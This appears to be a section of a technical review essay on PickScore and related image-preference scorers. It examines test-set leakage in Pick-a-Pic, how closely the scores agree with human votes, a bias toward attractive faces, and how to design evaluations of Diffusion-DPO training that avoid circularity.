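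### Training examples in the test set

The two releases of Pick-a-Pic overlap, which affects some of these measurements. In *PAL*, Chen and colleagues found that 10,587 of the 18,391 v2 test examples without ties (58%) also occur in v1's training or validation data. The test prompts for v2 were apparently drawn afresh from a pool that included prompts used for training in v1.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy separately on the two parts of the test set:

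| Scorer | Preference data it learned from | 7,804 new examples | 10,587 overlapping examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | v1 | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| PAL | v1 | 70.0% | 79.3% |
| PAL | v2 | 70.5% | 68.7% |

CLIP does worse on the overlapping examples than on the new ones, so the overlapping examples aren't inherently easier. PickScore's lead over CLIP is 5.5 percentage points on the new examples and 15.6 on the overlapping ones. The clearest evidence of a leak is that PAL's accuracy on the overlapping examples falls by more than ten points when it is trained on v2 instead of v1.

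The overlap therefore makes accuracy on the v2 test set unreliable for any scorer trained on v1. On the overlapping and new examples together, PickScore would reach about 71.6%, 3.5 points above its accuracy on the new examples alone. Comparing PickScore with HPS or ImageReward on this set would be unfair to those two, because neither trained on these labels. PickScore's original accuracy of 70.5% isn't affected, because it was measured on v1's own test set.

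Results for newly generated images are also largely unaffected by overlap between training and test data. When researchers generate images from v2 test prompts and score them with PickScore, the images are new, so PickScore cannot have memorized labels for them. PickScore may have trained on other images for the same prompt, but this applies equally to both generators in a comparison. A generator trained on v1 could have an advantage because its training data may include some v2 test prompts, but a generator trained on v2 would not, since v2's training and test prompts are separate.

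### How well PickScore tracks people

PickScore agrees with people when the differences between generators are large. In a test using about 14,000 choices, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with users' ratings of 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale, compared with 0.49 for ImageReward. On the MS-COCO captions, Kirstain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.917 between PickScore's win rates and those from human raters.

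The MS-COCO result depends less on the app, because the prompts came from elsewhere and the raters were friends and colleagues of the team. But it covers only nine combinations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.98. Both tests also include obvious contrasts, such as a guidance scale of 3 against one of 9. Two versions of Diffusion-DPO usually differ much less, so a scorer that ranks generators well may still fail to distinguish between those versions.

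A third experiment tested whether people like the images that PickScore ranks highest. Kirstain and colleagues used Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to generate 100 images for each of 100 test prompts, then asked raters to compare PickScore's top choice with an alternative. The raters preferred PickScore's choice:

- 71.4% of the time over a random image made from the plain prompt;
- 71.3% of the time over CLIP's top choice;
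- 85.1% of the time over the aesthetic score's top choice.

This is good evidence that PickScore can find better images among those a generator already makes. But training changes the generator, so it can produce images unlike any that PickScore learned from.

### When a higher score means a worse match

Kirstain and colleagues noticed that the images PickScore favored were often more attractive than those CLIP favored, but sometimes matched the prompt less well. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also describes PickScore as giving less weight to the prompt than ImageReward, whose annotators explicitly rated how well images matched it. The LPO paper's measurements don't clearly support this claim. On held-out Pick-a-Pic pairs, PickScore's margins correlated at 0.40 with VQAScore's and 0.49 with the CLIP score's, compared with 0.42 and 0.43 for ImageReward's.

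Training a model with a reward based on PickScore can raise its PickScore while making it worse at following prompts. The LPO paper also tested SPO, the step-by-step method from Liang and colleagues, which uses this kind of reward. On SD1.5, SPO raised PickScore from 20.56 to 21.22, but the share of GenEval prompts that the model got right fell from 42.6% to 40.5%. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO had a lower PickScore (20.99) but a higher GenEval score (43.8%), so comparing the two methods by PickScore alone would favor the one that made prompt-following worse.

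In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 portraits along 40 attributes, one at a time and at four strengths, and scored the resulting 16,000 images against the caption "a photo of a face". Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). Its correlation with ImageReward was only 0.30. Unmodified CLIP showed no such pattern, so the bias toward attractive faces probably comes from the preference data.

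The scorers may simply reflect human preferences. Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Pick-a-Pic's instruction, "Click the image you personally prefer", is closer to the question about aesthetic preference.

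This bias makes a scorer better at predicting what people will click on, but it becomes an error when the prompt asks for something else. Mannering and colleagues gave several generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For PixArt-α, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even as the images moved away from the prompt and their predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

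The effect is weaker in ordinary use. For faces made by five generators from varied prompts, PickScore's correlation with predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.13 to 0.25, so predicted attractiveness accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in scores. Mannering and colleagues reduced the correlation to between 0.03 and 0.11 by adding a correction for attractiveness to each score. Researchers could apply the same correction to the scores of a generator's portraits before and after Diffusion-DPO to see how much of the PickScore gain comes from more attractive faces.

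Scorers also differ in the lighting and colour they reward. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting, or filling in a missing part of an image. Training one inpainting model on HPSv2's preferences produced excessive brightness, cluttered detail and unnaturally vivid colours, whereas PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. If the same is true of whole images, a gain on both scorers is unlikely to come from brightness alone. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that averaging the choices of several scorers made models less prone to exploiting such biases during training. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the scorers share, such as the one towards attractive faces.

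### Scores compared with votes

Human votes offer a way to check whether a PickScore gain is the right size. The table converts the average PickScore gap d between two models into the win rate it implies, σ(d):

| Comparison | PickScore gap | Implied win rate | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, FiFA against full data | 0.07 | 52% | 60% of votes, without ties |
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DRO against no training | 0.84 | 70% | 75% of prompts |
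| SD1.5, Diffusion-DRO against fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.21 | 55% | 57% of prompts |

The first comparison is more exact because Yang and colleagues took the prompts for their vote from the HPSv2 benchmark, and the PickScore gap in the table comes from that full benchmark. FiFA's advantage in overall quality was clearer in the vote, which had three annotators per prompt, than in the PickScore results, even though PickScore was used to choose the training pairs. The vote therefore doesn't suggest that circular scoring exaggerated FiFA's advantage on SDXL. There was no vote on SD1.5, where the PickScore advantage was much larger.

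The Diffusion-DRO comparisons are rougher because people voted on images from HPSv2 prompts, while the PickScores come from Pick-a-Pic prompts. Counting prompts won instead of votes also exaggerates a consistent lead. A model with a 60% chance of getting each vote would win nearly 90% of the prompts.

In the LPO paper, five expert evaluators scored images generated from 100 HPSv2 benchmark prompts and 100 prompts from DPG-Bench, a set of long, detailed prompts. They rated every image for general preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt. LPO beat both SPO and Diffusion-DPO on all three criteria, as it had on most automatic measures. Its lead in matching the prompt was smaller than on GenEval and T2I-CompBench++. The paper attributes this to the evaluation prompts, which weren't designed to test that ability.

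These votes favour the same methods as the scorers' results, but they compare whole training methods, so they don't show how much of a gain comes from the cleaned pairs. Zhang and colleagues report no vote on their relabelled data, so it isn't known whether people would notice the improvement measured by the four scorers.

### A test that would break the circle

A better experiment would train the same generator several times, changing only the training pairs. One run would use the full dataset, one a random subset, one a subset chosen by PickScore, and one a subset of the same size chosen by a scorer trained on other people's choices. Each run would need several repeats to show how much results vary by chance. The scorer that selected the pairs should not be used to choose or grade the final checkpoint.

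Researchers could also run a version of this test using only Pick-a-Pic. They would divide its users into two groups with no prompts in common, train a separate PickScore on each group, then filter the training pairs with one scorer and grade the resulting model's images with the other. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight A100 GPUs, so the extra scorers would take little compute. If FiFA's advantage shrank under the second scorer, part of it came from quirks of the first. The test would miss biases that both groups of users share or that both scorers inherit from CLIP.

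Catching those requires a grader trained on different data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer trained on about five million pairs of votes from the Arena leaderboard. These votes, from April 2025 to June 2026, come from a different site and cover much newer images, made by more than 100 generators. The voters may still favour attractive faces. When Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from their participants' rankings, attractive AI-generated faces led less attractive real photographs by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning two comparisons in three.

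The final evaluation should use human raters as well as a scoring model, along with an automatic check, such as GenEval, of whether the images match their prompts. The raters shouldn't know which model made which image, and they should rate appearance and match to the prompt separately. The prompts should come from outside the datasets used for training and filtering. If each prompt counts as one result, a study needs about 190 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 preference at the 5% significance level, and about 780 for a 55–45 preference.
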